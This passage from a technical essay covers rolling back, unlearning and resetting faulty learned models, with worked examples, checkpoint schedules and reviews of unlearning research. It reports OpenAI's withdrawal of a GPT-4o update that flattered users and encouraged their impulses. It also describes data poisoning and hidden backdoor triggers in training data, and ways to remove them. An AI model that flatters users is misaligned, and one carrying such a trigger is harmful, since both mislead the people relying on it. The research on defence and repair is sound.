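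The log takes little storage, at 4.1 megabytes for the largest model compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The replay, however, can take nearly as much computation as the original training, depending on where the bad records are. When Abdullah X removed records from late in a run, the replay covered 41% of the steps. When the records were scattered at random through the largest model's run, the replay took 3,136 seconds, and the original training had taken 3,183. If m bad records are at random positions and there is a checkpoint just before the first of them, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m + 1), which is half the run for one record and 95% for 20.

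Replay works well when a sensor fails on day 60, because all the bad records come after that day. It works poorly against an attacker who plants a few records every month, which is partly why researchers look for ways to remove a record's influence without replay.

A live system must also process the new data that arrives during the replay. If the backlog is B days and the system replays data r times as fast as it arrives, catching up takes B/(r − 1) days. The 16-day backlog from the checkpoint to day 75 would take about 1.8 days to clear at r = 10 and 16 days at r = 2. A system that needs all its computing power to keep up with incoming data cannot clear a backlog.

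### Correct records from a faulty system

The records that remain after filtering can each be accurate but misleading as a collection, because the faulty system chose what to observe after the fault began. Exact replay doesn't correct this, because it can't supply the data that a healthy system would have gathered.

In an invented example, a system chooses which payments a human should check for fraud and learns only from the checked payments. Out of 10,000 payments, 1,000 are large and 9,000 are small. Fraud accounts for 10% of the large payments and 2% of the small ones, so the true fraud rate is 2.8%. A fault makes the system send half of the large payments for checking but only 5% of the small ones.

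| | Payments | Chance of a check | Checked | Fraud found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 50 | 2 |
| Small | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 9 | 20 |

The checkers make no mistakes, but 59 of the 950 payments they checked (6.2%) are fraudulent, which is more than twice the true rate. A system that replayed these records without adjustment would learn this inflated rate.

Reweighting corrects this by giving each record a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability that the system would have selected it. The 50 large frauds then count as 100 and the 9 small ones as 180, for a total of 280 out of 10,000, the correct rate of 2.8%.

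This works only if the system made its choices partly at random and logged the probabilities. It is also unreliable when π is very small. If the fault had cut the checks on small payments to one in a thousand, only about 9 small payments would have been checked, each with a weight of 1,000. There is an 83% chance that none of the 9 would be fraudulent, which would make the estimated number of frauds among small payments zero. A single fraud among the 9 would make the estimate 1,000, when the real number is 180. If the system never checked small payments, weighting cannot recover the missing information.

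Long chains of decisions are even harder to reweight because the weights multiply. If a healthy system would have been twice as likely to make each of 20 successive choices, the record of that sequence needs a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Reweighting individual records also doesn't help much when the fault changed the people or machines being observed. Cursor's model, for example, drifted towards asking clarifying questions, and a user who has just answered three of them is in a different situation from one who got an edit straight away.

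The remedy in these cases is fresh data. Operators can run the restored checkpoint for a while, with limits, and give the data it collects more weight than data from the faulty period. They can also prepare by choosing a small share of cases, say 1%, at random, so that those records stay representative whatever else goes wrong.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Engineers save many checkpoints solely for crash recovery. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes saving every two steps during one large training run, so that a machine failure would lose at most two steps of work. For crash recovery, the newest checkpoint is the best one and older ones soon become useless. Recovering from a slow fault, however, requires a checkpoint saved before the fault began. In the two-number example, the last clean checkpoint is 16 days old when somebody notices the problem, so an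 operator who kept daily checkpoints for two weeks would have only faulty ones.

Checkpoints need to last at least as long as

longest expected detection delay + time to investigate + spacing between checkpoints

If a fault takes 15 days to detect and 5 to investigate, and the system saves a checkpoint daily, each checkpoint must be kept for 21 days. The extra day is needed because the fault may begin just before a save, which leaves the previous checkpoint as the last clean one. Suspending deletion as soon as someone suspects a fault removes the need to allow for the 5 days of investigation, and adds very little expense.

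The detection delay is the hardest number to choose. If delays averaged 10 days and followed an exponential distribution, 25% of faults would go unnoticed for more than 14 days and 5% for more than 30. Drift of the kind described in the first section could take far longer to notice.

Keeping everything is expensive, but old checkpoints can be further apart than new ones. One possible schedule is:

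| Age of checkpoint | Spacing | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 days | Hourly | 48 |
| 2 to 30 days | Daily | 28 |
| 30 to 182 days | Weekly | 22 |

This schedule keeps 98 checkpoints, which take up about 11 terabytes at 112 gigabytes each. Keeping every hourly checkpoint for the same 182 days would require storing 4,368 checkpoints, or about 489 terabytes. However, with the thinner schedule, the last clean checkpoint may date from almost a week before the onset of an old fault, so the replay may include as much as an extra week of data.

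The logs need to last as long as the checkpoints. Without them, operators can restore an old checkpoint but can't replay the data that came after it, and the older the checkpoint, the more the system has to relearn. Long retention can also conflict with privacy. A checkpoint from five months ago may reflect data that someone has since asked to have deleted, and restoring that checkpoint would bring back the data's influence.

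### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 was a very large-scale rollback, though it reversed a released update rather than online learning. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulses. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation, which reduced much of the problem without changing the weights. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version back before paying users did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

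Conditions were nearly ideal for a rollback. The detection delay was about three days, the previous version had been in service the week before, and the world had barely changed since. In the example's terms, d was close to zero.

The rollback still discarded changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI gave no figures for these gains, so nobody outside the company can say how much was lost. Recovering them by something like filtered replay would also have been difficult. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, but in a later, fuller account the company said it suspected that several changes had caused it together. If so, testing each change alone would not reveal the problem, and testing every combination would take far more work, since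 ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways.

The case also shows how a restored or replayed model could pass its tests and still be faulty. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests.

### Pioneer Agent's rule

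In a continual system, rollbacks may be routine. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs small language models after deployment. It sorts a model's recorded mistakes into types, writes new training examples for the ones that training can fix, and retrains. If a retrain lowers the score, the agent immediately returns to the previous dataset and settings rather than adding more data to compensate. By default, a new model must score at least 96% on the recorded mistakes and miss no more than two questions from a sample that the old model answered correctly. It must also pass the previous round's test.

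Each retrain starts from the original base model, never from the last fine-tuned version. The current dataset therefore determines what the model has learned, and retraining on an old dataset restores the old behaviour without having to undo individual updates. This is practical for small models, some of which train in two to five minutes, but would be much less practical for a model that has learned from months of data.

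In one test, a model sorted requests from the public CLINC150 dataset into 30 types and got 2,546 of 2,999 right (84.9%). An agent retrained it on 1,254 examples. The new model corrected 450 of the 453 earlier mistakes (99.3%) but got one of 198 previously correct answers wrong. The agent then added 17 examples aimed at two of the three remaining mistakes, but the score fell to 98.5%, so it undid the change.

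Atreja and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all the requests and the second only those that the old model got wrong. The training examples also included corrected versions of those mistakes, so part of the 99.3% may reflect memorisation. The case does show that 17 well-meant examples can make a model worse overall, and that reverting them was easy because the model had learned nothing else in the meantime.

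In the same work, the team trained a model on mathematics problems of which 40% were "poisoned", for example by a false premise or an attempt to hijack the model. The model scored 64.4%, even though every problem came with a corrected answer. Training on clean problems alone gave 71.2%. The agent, which removed the poison but kept harmless flaws such as typing errors, reached 72.2%. Atreja and colleagues think that the typing errors made the model more robust. That seems doubtful, since the clean-only model did slightly better on the flawed test questions, with 62.6% against 61.7%. Removing the poison accounts for nearly all of the benefit. However, the team created the poison artificially, and real bad records may be harder to recognise.

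### What rollback leaves unchanged

Restoring the learned state changes what the system does next, but does not undo the flight loads a faulty controller has already put on an airframe or the decisions people made on a flattering chatbot's advice. Other systems may have trained on the faulty system's output. People adapt too, like the NF-15B pilot who had unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally. To find such effects, operators need a log that links each external action to the version of the learned state that produced it. They can then review each action since the fault began and reverse, correct or disclose it.

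Restoring an agent's memory from a checkpoint can make it repeat actions it has already taken. Suppose an agent pays a supplier on day 70, and on day 75 its operators restore its memory from day 59. The agent then finds the invoice but no record of the payment, so it pays again. Operators can avoid this by storing the agent's record of its actions separately from its lessons and habits, and restoring only the lessons and habits to day 59.

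## Removing the influence of particular data

Filtered replay can mean repeating almost all of training when the bad records are scattered through it. Selective unlearning aims for the same result with less work by changing the current model to remove the influence of the records engineers have listed as bad.

### What counts as removal

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, so two runs on the same data produce different models. There is no single correct model to aim for. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define removal by comparing distributions. Imagine training many models on all the data and then removing a record z from each, and training many others on everything except z. The removal is exact if

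distribution of U(A(D), z) = distribution of A(D without z)

where D is the data, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. An approximate method makes the two distributions similar but not identical.

This definition comes from privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of their data, and it fits repair imperfectly. It is stricter than necessary, because a bad reading can still slightly influence a flight controller as long as the controller flies properly. Bourtoule and colleagues leave poisoned data out of their study for this reason. The definition can also be too weak, because a model may meet it for every record listed for deletion and still misbehave if the list is incomplete.

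Exact removal is easy for some simple models. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the original unlearning method, by Cao and Yang, for models that depend on the data only through a few sums. Removing 10 from the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 means subtracting it from the total and reducing the count by one, which leaves 6/3 = 2. Basic recursive least squares also depends only on sums, so engineers can delete a logged reading from it in the same way. A neural network has no such sums, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced.

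### Exact removal with SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact removal from neural networks by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. Each model is trained on its shard slice by slice, with a checkpoint saved before each new slice. The system makes predictions by voting or averaging across the models' outputs. To remove a record, engineers restore the affected model to the checkpoint from just before the record's slice and retrain it from there without that record.

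Suppose a service has a million records in 20 shards of 50 slices each, so a slice holds 1,000 records. If each model goes through its slices once, removing a record requires this share of the original training:

| | Record in the first slice | Record in the last slice |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no checkpoints | 100% | 100% |
| One model, 50 slices | 100% | 2% |
| 20 shards, no checkpoints | 5% | 5% |
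| 20 shards of 50 slices | 5% | 0.1% |

SISA therefore saves 95% of the retraining work for an early record and 99.9% for a late one. The version that Bourtoule and colleagues tested saves slightly less on late records because each stage trains on all the slices so far. If every stage makes the same number of passes, the last of 50 stages takes 50 of the shard's 1,275 slice-passes, or about 0.2% of the training across all shards.

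Slicing alone is the same as rollback with filtered replay. The extra saving for early records comes from sharding, and it disappears if the bad records are in many shards. Eight randomly distributed bad records would affect about 7 of the 20 shards, and 60 would affect about 19. This fits the finding by Bourtoule and colleagues that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many removals as shards. A broken sensor could easily produce thousands of bad readings. Engineers could put all the data from one sensor in one shard, but the model for that shard would then learn only from that sensor.

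SISA also reduces accuracy, since each model learns from a twentieth of the data. In the 2019 tests, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 removals from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 removals from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 removals, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about 2 points.

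Researchers are still adapting the method. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove a whole category of images. But the storage and computation it requires make it unattractive for large models. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section, 1,000 checkpoints of 112 gigabytes each would take up 112 terabytes, and the service would have to run 20 models to answer each request. Engineers also have to choose SISA before training begins, so it can't help with a fault in a model trained without it.

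### Approximate removal

A Newton-style step estimates where the parameters would have settled without the unwanted record. It starts from a model at the minimum of its total loss, where the gradients of all the records add up to zero. The gradients of the remaining records therefore add up to the opposite of the removed record's gradient. One step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump towards its minimum, then gives

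θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining records' total loss.

In the earlier averaging example, the model's estimate was 4 and the gradient for the record 10 was −6. The three remaining records have a total curvature of 3, so the Newton step gives a new estimate of 4 − 6/3 = 2, which is the exact answer. The influence function gave 2.5 because it used the curvature of all four records. The Newton step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, it leaves an error.

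*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) applies this step to linear models and limits the error that remains. It also adds random noise to the training loss to hide what is left of the record, which matters for privacy but not for repair. Inverting H takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) adds that the inversion can be numerically unstable in large models and that the method relies on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Neural networks don't have one. The Newton step is therefore more useful for a small estimator in a controller than for a language model.

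Gradient ascent is much cheaper. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each record, and ascent raises it on the records to forget. A second term lowers the loss on a sample of good records to protect the model's other behaviour:

θ_new = θ + η · [∇L(forget) − λ · ∇L(retain)]

Here η is the step size and λ the strength of the protection. Researchers call this combination gradient difference.

However, a model that never saw a record usually isn't as wrong about it as possible. Suppose the estimate is the same 4, the record to forget is 10, and the average loss on 1, 2 and 3 is the protection. Repeated steps take the estimate to −6 with λ = 2, to 0 with λ = 5, and to about 1.84 with λ = 50. With λ at 1 or below, the estimate falls forever. It passes through the correct value of 2 on the way down, but an operator would need an independent test to know when to stop.

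### Why later learning gets in the way

In the two-number example, the state on day 75 is (1.7, 1.0), and the sensor fault contributed (0.2, 0.6) of it. Subtracting the full fault effect gives the correct state, (1.5, 0.4). Subtracting half of it gives (1.6, 0.7), with an error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Subtracting twice the effect gives an error of 0.40, the same as subtracting nothing. A rough estimate of the effect's size is therefore useful if the direction is right.

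The effect of a bad record changes as learning continues. Suppose a system stores one number and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reading. The number is correct at 5 when a faulty reading of 15 raises it to 6. Ten good readings of 5 follow, and each removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the number ends at about 5.35. If an engineer then subtracts the original logged update of 1, the number falls to 4.35. The error grows from 0.35 to 0.65 because the later readings had already undone most of the damage. From the seventh good reading onwards, subtracting the original update is worse than leaving the number alone.

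For a network trained with plain gradient steps, a small disturbance δ from a bad record has this approximate effect after n more updates:

(I − ηHₙ) · … · (I − ηH₂) · (I − ηH₁) · δ

where each H is the curvature of the loss at one of the later updates. Each factor describes how one update changes the disturbance. In some directions the disturbance shrinks, as in the example, but in others it can grow. Subtracting δ itself ignores all these factors.

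A method called amnesiac unlearning subtracts logged updates. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Past* that it needs enormous storage, because it keeps a full set of parameter changes for every step that engineers might want to undo. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, storing 100,000 steps would take 1.6 petabytes.

Gradient ascent has a related problem, since its result depends on the order in which the model learned its data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models with more parameters than data points in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. In their proof, two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and then go through identical gradient ascent. Ascent moves a model further when its error on the unwanted data is larger, so any difference between the two models' errors on that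 data grows at every step. A difference that grows by 5% a step is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps, so the two models can't both end up close to the one that retraining would have produced.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in sequence, changing only the position of the dataset they would later remove, which taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one round of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 7.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 0.2 if it had learned them last. In 13 of 15 comparisons across five models and three removal methods, the dataset was hardest to remove when it came last. The effect on the models' accuracy at school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20% with the order.

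The theorem covers only methods that use just the gradients on the unwanted data. An operator with checkpoints, logs or good training data can also use other methods. Recent faults were the hardest to remove by gradient ascent in these experiments, but they are the easiest to repair by rollback and replay.

### Model state arithmetic

Model state arithmetic, the method that Rezaei and colleagues propose, uses an old checkpoint to estimate what the bad data did to the current model. It has three steps:

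1. Take a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model first saw the bad data.
2. Train a copy of it on the bad data alone, which gives θ₁.
3. Subtract a multiple of the difference from the current model θ:

θ_new = θ − c · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The constant c sets the strength of the correction. Engineers can also train the checkpoint on a similarly sized sample of good data and add a multiple of the resulting change, to protect what the model should keep.

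In the two-number example, the engineers would train the day-59 checkpoint, (1.0, 0.4), on the faulty readings. If this moved it to (1.2, 1.0), the fault's contribution would be the difference, (0.2, 0.6), and they could subtract that from the current state without losing the useful change in *a*. In the single-number example, the method would estimate an effect of 1 when only 0.35 is left, so the constant c should be 0.35. A single constant can't correct every direction in a large network, where later training may have erased some effects and strengthened others.

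The main advantage over replay is that the work depends on the amount of bad data, not on how much the system has learned since. Starting from an old checkpoint also matters. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that a model that has already absorbed the bad data gives an imprecise estimate when retrained on it.

Their most relevant test uses the RESTOR benchmark. They trained models on false information about well-known people and other real subjects, applied each repair, and asked 1,051 questions about those subjects. They compared the results with those of a model never trained on the false information.

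| Model tested | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the false information | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| Corrupted, no repair | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Model state arithmetic, latest clean checkpoint | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| Model state arithmetic, much older checkpoint | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| Negative preference optimization | 48.5% | 34.7% |
| Same arithmetic, starting from the corrupted model | 44.5% | 38.5% |
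| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 21.3% |

With the latest clean checkpoint, model state arithmetic recovered 96% of the lost accuracy in Llama and 84% in OLMo. Negative preference optimization, a gentler form of gradient ascent that weakens as the unwanted answer becomes less likely, helped one model a little and harmed the other. Gradient difference left both models far worse than they were without any repair.

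The older OLMo checkpoint had been trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for the model just before the corruption, but repairing from it still recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The checkpoint's age mattered more on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learned facts about 200 invented authors and then had to forget 10% of those authors. After repair from the 500-billion-token checkpoint, an OLMo model answered 64% of questions about the remaining authors acceptably, compared with 82% to 85% after repair from later checkpoints and 94% before any repair.

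Unlike RESTOR, TOFU also shows that making a model forget an author is easier than making it answer as though it had never been trained on that author. Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which of several reference answers each reply most resembled. After the best repairs, OLMo gave something other than the true answer more than 80% of the time, but its reply matched that of a model never trained on the author at most 45% of the time. This difference matters more for privacy than for faults with a clear right answer, as in RESTOR.

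Two further experiments come closer to continual learning. In the first, a small Llama model was trained on the TOFU facts and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. The later training by itself made the model forget the true answer to 48% of questions, up from 5%, but also erased much of what the model should have kept. Model state arithmetic raised the share of forgotten answers to 83%, the same as for a model that had never learned those facts. In the second experiment, the model was trained on the facts, then the web text, then the facts again. Checkpoints from before the first exposure worked best. After an intermittent fault, engineers should therefore look for a checkpoint from before its first episode, even if a later one passes the tests.

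These experiments keep the unwanted data in separate blocks, while a live system mixes good and bad records for days. Choosing c is also harder in practice. In the TOFU tests, Rezaei and colleagues chose it partly by comparing answers with those of the never-trained model, which an operator wouldn't have. In RESTOR, they chose it using a tenth of the questions, and an operator with a good test for the fault could do something similar. The arithmetic repairs only the weights, so engineers have to clean the rest of the learned state separately.

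### When the list of bad records is incomplete

All the methods so far assume that engineers know which records are bad, but after an attack they may have found only some of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used the name corrective unlearning for the task of repairing the damage from all the corrupted data when only part of it is known.

The experiments used image classifiers and two kinds of corrupted training data. The first kind added a small white patch to 1% of the training images and labelled them all as the same class, so that the patch became a hidden trigger for that class. The second swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. Each repair method then received between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images.

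Retraining from scratch without the known bad images is the standard that other methods try to match, but it had no effect on the trigger until at least 80% of the bad images had been identified. The classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, had learned from 500 poisoned images, so removing 80% of them still left 100, and a model can learn a simple, consistent trigger from very few examples. With the label swaps, retraining improved steadily as more bad images were identified. Methods that continue training on the supposedly clean data also struggled to remove the trigger, because that data still contained it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise rejects retraining as the gold standard when some manipulated data remains undiscovered.

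One method, selective synaptic dampening, did remove the trigger with only 10% of the bad images known. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the bad data than to the rest, and the trigger depended on a few such weights. The method had no effect on the cat–dog confusion, which had spread across many weights. Removing the trigger also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points.

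*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains such results by the regularity of the corruption, meaning how much the bad records have in common. A trigger is highly regular, so the model can relearn it from a few missed examples. Random labelling errors share no pattern, so a missed one does little harm beyond that record.

The REM method adds spare neurons to the trained network and uses negative preference optimization to weaken the corruption in the original part. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, including the bad records. Each record not known to be bad uses its own random selection of the spare neurons, while all the known bad records share one selection, which learns the corruption. Engineers then delete all the spare neurons, which can also remove corruption learned from undiscovered bad records.

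The results in this table are averages over three kinds of corruption and over lists that contained 10% to 100% of 1,000 bad CIFAR-10 images. The middle column shows how well the model's answers on the corrupted images match the correct labels.

| Repair | Correct on corrupted images | Correct on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
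| Potion, a method designed for triggers | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Negative preference optimization | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM performed much better than the other methods, but it needs the original training data and was tested on small image classifiers. The tests also assume that every record on the list is bad. A list based on attribution scores would probably include some good records.

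If the original data is gone, engineers may still be able to reproduce the fault with artificial examples. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) make a small set of bad examples, for instance by adding the suspected trigger to new images. They train the faulty model further on these examples, then subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change from the faulty model. For triggers, they choose the smallest multiple that reduces the attack's success rate on the artificial examples to 1% or less. They report that this nearly eliminates the attack and, for wrong labels, recovers much of the lost accuracy.

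This seems to conflict with the RESTOR results, where a subtraction based on the corrupted model achieved almost nothing. One possible explanation is that any image with the right patch activates the same trigger, while false statements about different people have little in common. The method also depends on engineers correctly guessing the type of corruption.

A complete list of the records to remove is more realistic when the fault has clear boundaries. If one sensor failed on day 60, engineers can remove all its readings from that day on, though this also discards some good ones. An attack spread across many accounts has no such boundary, so removing only the records that look suspicious may leave the fault in place.

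### What returns after more training

A removed behaviour can come back when the model is trained again or its weights are rounded. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned language models on facts related to those that unlearning was supposed to have removed. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the removed facts, although the new training data didn't contain them. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some methods left 21% of the unwanted knowledge in a model at full precision, and that rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%. The removal had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change.

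More recent work suggests that the problem remains. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, cite 2026 studies in which forgotten knowledge returned after fine-tuning on data that the model was supposed to retain, or after a single fine-tuning step. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, designed a removal method, LOCUS, partly to resist this. In their tests, LOCUS slowed the return of the removed ability, but strong enough fine-tuning still restored part of it.

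For an ordinary model, further training of this kind may require an attacker. A continually learning system trains routinely, so a repair that lasts only until the weights change is of little use. However, most of these experiments test attempts to hide true knowledge, which the model can reconstruct with the help of other true facts. When the problem is a fault, good data may help to correct it. For example, new readings from a working sensor contradict what the model learned from a broken one, so further learning should help the repair. A hidden trigger is more dangerous because ordinary data doesn't contain it, so later training doesn't contradict it.

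Rollback with filtered replay avoids this problem if the list of bad records is complete. The restored model never learned the fault, so it contains no hidden trace of it that later training could revive.

### Damage that looks like success

A model can also stop showing a fault because it has become worse overall. On RESTOR, gradient difference probably made the false answers less likely, but it also made the correct ones less likely. A test that checked only for the false answers could have counted this as a success.

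Das and Roy measured the side effects of removing knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In Qwen3-8B, a language model, gradient ascent across all the weights lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects from 62.1% to 39.8%, but the model kept only 87.4% of its performance on general tests. Gradient difference removed slightly less of the knowledge but kept 91.2% of general performance. LOCUS, which changes only a small set of weights, lowered accuracy to 38.9% and kept 95.8%. Random guessing among four choices would score 25%, so even the LOCUS model still had some of the knowledge.

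Finding where a model stores something isn't enough to confine the changes. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known locations, and the storage location was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts.

General tests can miss damage close to the target, such as a loss of ordinary biology after the removal of knowledge about biological weapons. TRIAGE, the evaluation method by Ataee and Triantafillou, therefore uses three sets of text: the material to forget, harmless material from the same field, and general text. For each set, it measures how strongly the model's loss depends on each parameter i:

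Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

It then compares these values before and after the removal. If they barely change on any of the three sets, the method has done almost nothing inside the model. If they change about as much on general text as on the target, the damage is widespread.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 removal methods and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model in very different ways. One method, representation misdirection, disturbs the model's internal signals when it reads the unwanted material. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the sensitivities by 7.05% on the target, 6.04% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.24% on general text. Given their margins of error, the first two figures are too close to show that the method distinguished dangerous material from related harmless text. Perplexity rose roughly a hundredfold on the harmless text but didn't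 change on general text, so a check on general text alone would have missed the damage.

The sensitivities can show that something in the model has changed, but not that the knowledge is gone. A small change doesn't always mean the removal failed, since removing a few shallowly learned records may not require a large one.

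## Resetting or removing one part of the learned state

State surgery resets or removes the part of the learned state that has gone wrong, rather than starting from a list of bad records as selective unlearning does. It often needs no training data, so it can be the quickest repair.

In the two-number example, the state on day 75 is (1.7, 1.0) and the correct values are (1.5, 0.4). Restoring only *b* from the checkpoint gives (1.7, 0.4), with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.40 for freezing and 0.25 for restoring the whole checkpoint. The remaining error comes from the fault having also moved *a* by 0.2. Restoring only *a* gives (1.0, 1.0) and an error of 0.61, which is worse than doing nothing.

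The example makes resetting one part look easier than it usually is, because each number affects the error separately. In most systems the parts work together, so resetting one can make another work less well.

### Clearing an integrator, resetting a gain

An integrator is the part of a controller that adds up past error:

u = K · e + I, where dI/dt = Kᵢ · e

Here u is the command, e is the error, I is the stored total, and K and Kᵢ are constants. If a sensor sticks, e never reaches zero and I keeps growing. Suppose an aircraft needs a steady 3-degree correction, which the integrator supplies, and a stuck sensor then pushes I from 3 to 13. Clearing I to zero removes the unwanted 10 degrees along with the 3 degrees the aircraft needs. Setting I back to 3 would remove only the unwanted 10. Either way, the sensor has to be working first, or I will start growing again.

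Resetting one gain can go wrong even when the engineer picks the right value. In the earlier example of parameter drift, the next output was (0.5 − p) × output + q, and the target was 1. The ideal pair was p = 0.5 and q = 1, but the controller had drifted to (1.4, 1.9), which also holds a steady output at 1. If an engineer resets p to 0.5 and leaves q at 1.9, the output goes to 1.9 at the next step and stays there. The drifted q had been compensating for the drifted p, so the engineer has to reset both. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found the same problem in their model of the NF-15B, where zeroing the weight behind the roll oscillation made the pitch disturbance worse.

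### Restoring fast learning without changing the estimate

Sometimes the estimate is worth keeping, but the system has become too slow to update it. In recursive least squares, this happens because each informative reading shrinks the gain matrix Γ, also called the covariance matrix. Lai and Bernstein (2023), in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares*, set out the standard update, which in the notation used here (with the signals φ as a row) is

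Γₖ₊₁⁻¹ = Γₖ⁻¹ + φₖᵀφₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + Γₖ₊₁ φₖᵀ (yₖ − φₖθₖ)

Covariance resetting replaces Γₖ in the first line with a larger matrix that engineers have chosen in advance. It doesn't touch the estimate θ.

Suppose a system estimates a single constant, with φ = 1 and Γ starting at 1. It has had 99 readings, so Γ is now 0.01, and the estimate is 5. The true value then jumps to 8.

| New readings | Estimate without a reset | Estimate after resetting Γ to 1 |
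|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.03 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 5.27 | 7.73 |
| 100 | 6.50 | 7.97 |

After the reset, one reading moves the estimate as far as a hundred would without it, even if that reading is wrong. A false reading of 15 would move the estimate from 5 to 10 right after a reset, but only to 5.1 otherwise. Engineers should therefore fix the data source before they reset Γ.

*Adaptive Observers for MIMO Discrete-Time LTI Systems* (2022) triggers the reset when the smallest eigenvalue of Γ falls below a limit, which means learning has almost stopped in some direction. Γ also needs an upper limit. Many systems continuously discount old readings instead of resetting, but then Γ grows whenever new readings carry no information. With a 1% discount per reading, 500 uninformative readings multiply Γ by about 150, and a little noise can then cause a large error in the estimate. One variant avoids this by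 letting Γ return to a chosen level, much as the Space Launch System's gain returns to 1.

Lai and Bernstein prove that, with noise-free readings, the estimate converges to a fixed true value if each reset raises Γ, Γ stays below a fixed limit, and the readings keep supplying information in every direction. An aircraft in steady flight may not meet the last condition, and a reset would then make the controller more sensitive without giving it anything to learn from.

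### Restoring layers and blending weights

Layers in a neural network depend on each other. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 in the first layer and by 3 in the second, and later training changes these to 3 and 2. Both versions multiply by 6. If engineers restore only the first layer, the network multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4, although neither version of that layer was faulty. Restoring selected layers works only if the other layers can still use their outputs. This is more likely when little has changed since the checkpoint, or when engineers briefly retrain the connection between restored and current layers on good data.

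Instead of choosing between old and new weights, engineers can blend them:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_current + λ · θ_old

In the two-number example, the best single λ is about 0.59, which leaves an error of about 0.11. This beats both freezing and rollback, but not restoring *b* alone. A separate λ for each number (2/7 for *a* and 1 for *b*) would reduce the error to zero, but finding those values requires a test for each number.

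In the tiny network, an even blend multiplies by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which is close to 6. But if later training had arrived at −2 and −3, which also multiply to 6, an even blend would set both layers' weights to zero. Blending preserves the rest of the behaviour only if the weights between the old and new versions also work. Engineers can check this by testing several values of λ.

In *One Step Learning, One Step Review*, Huang, Li and colleagues pull the weights part of the way back to their original values at every training step while the model learns a new task. The pull is stronger in the early layers, which detect general features such as colour and texture. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on the CIFAR-100 images from 87.76% to 92.89% for one type of image model, but by only 0.14 points for another. The results suggest that staying near the old weights needn't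 hinder useful learning, but the experiments tested learning new tasks, not repairing a fault. A constant pull also erodes any adaptation that the training data doesn't renew. If each step moves the weights 1% of the way back, only 37% of an update is left after 100 steps.

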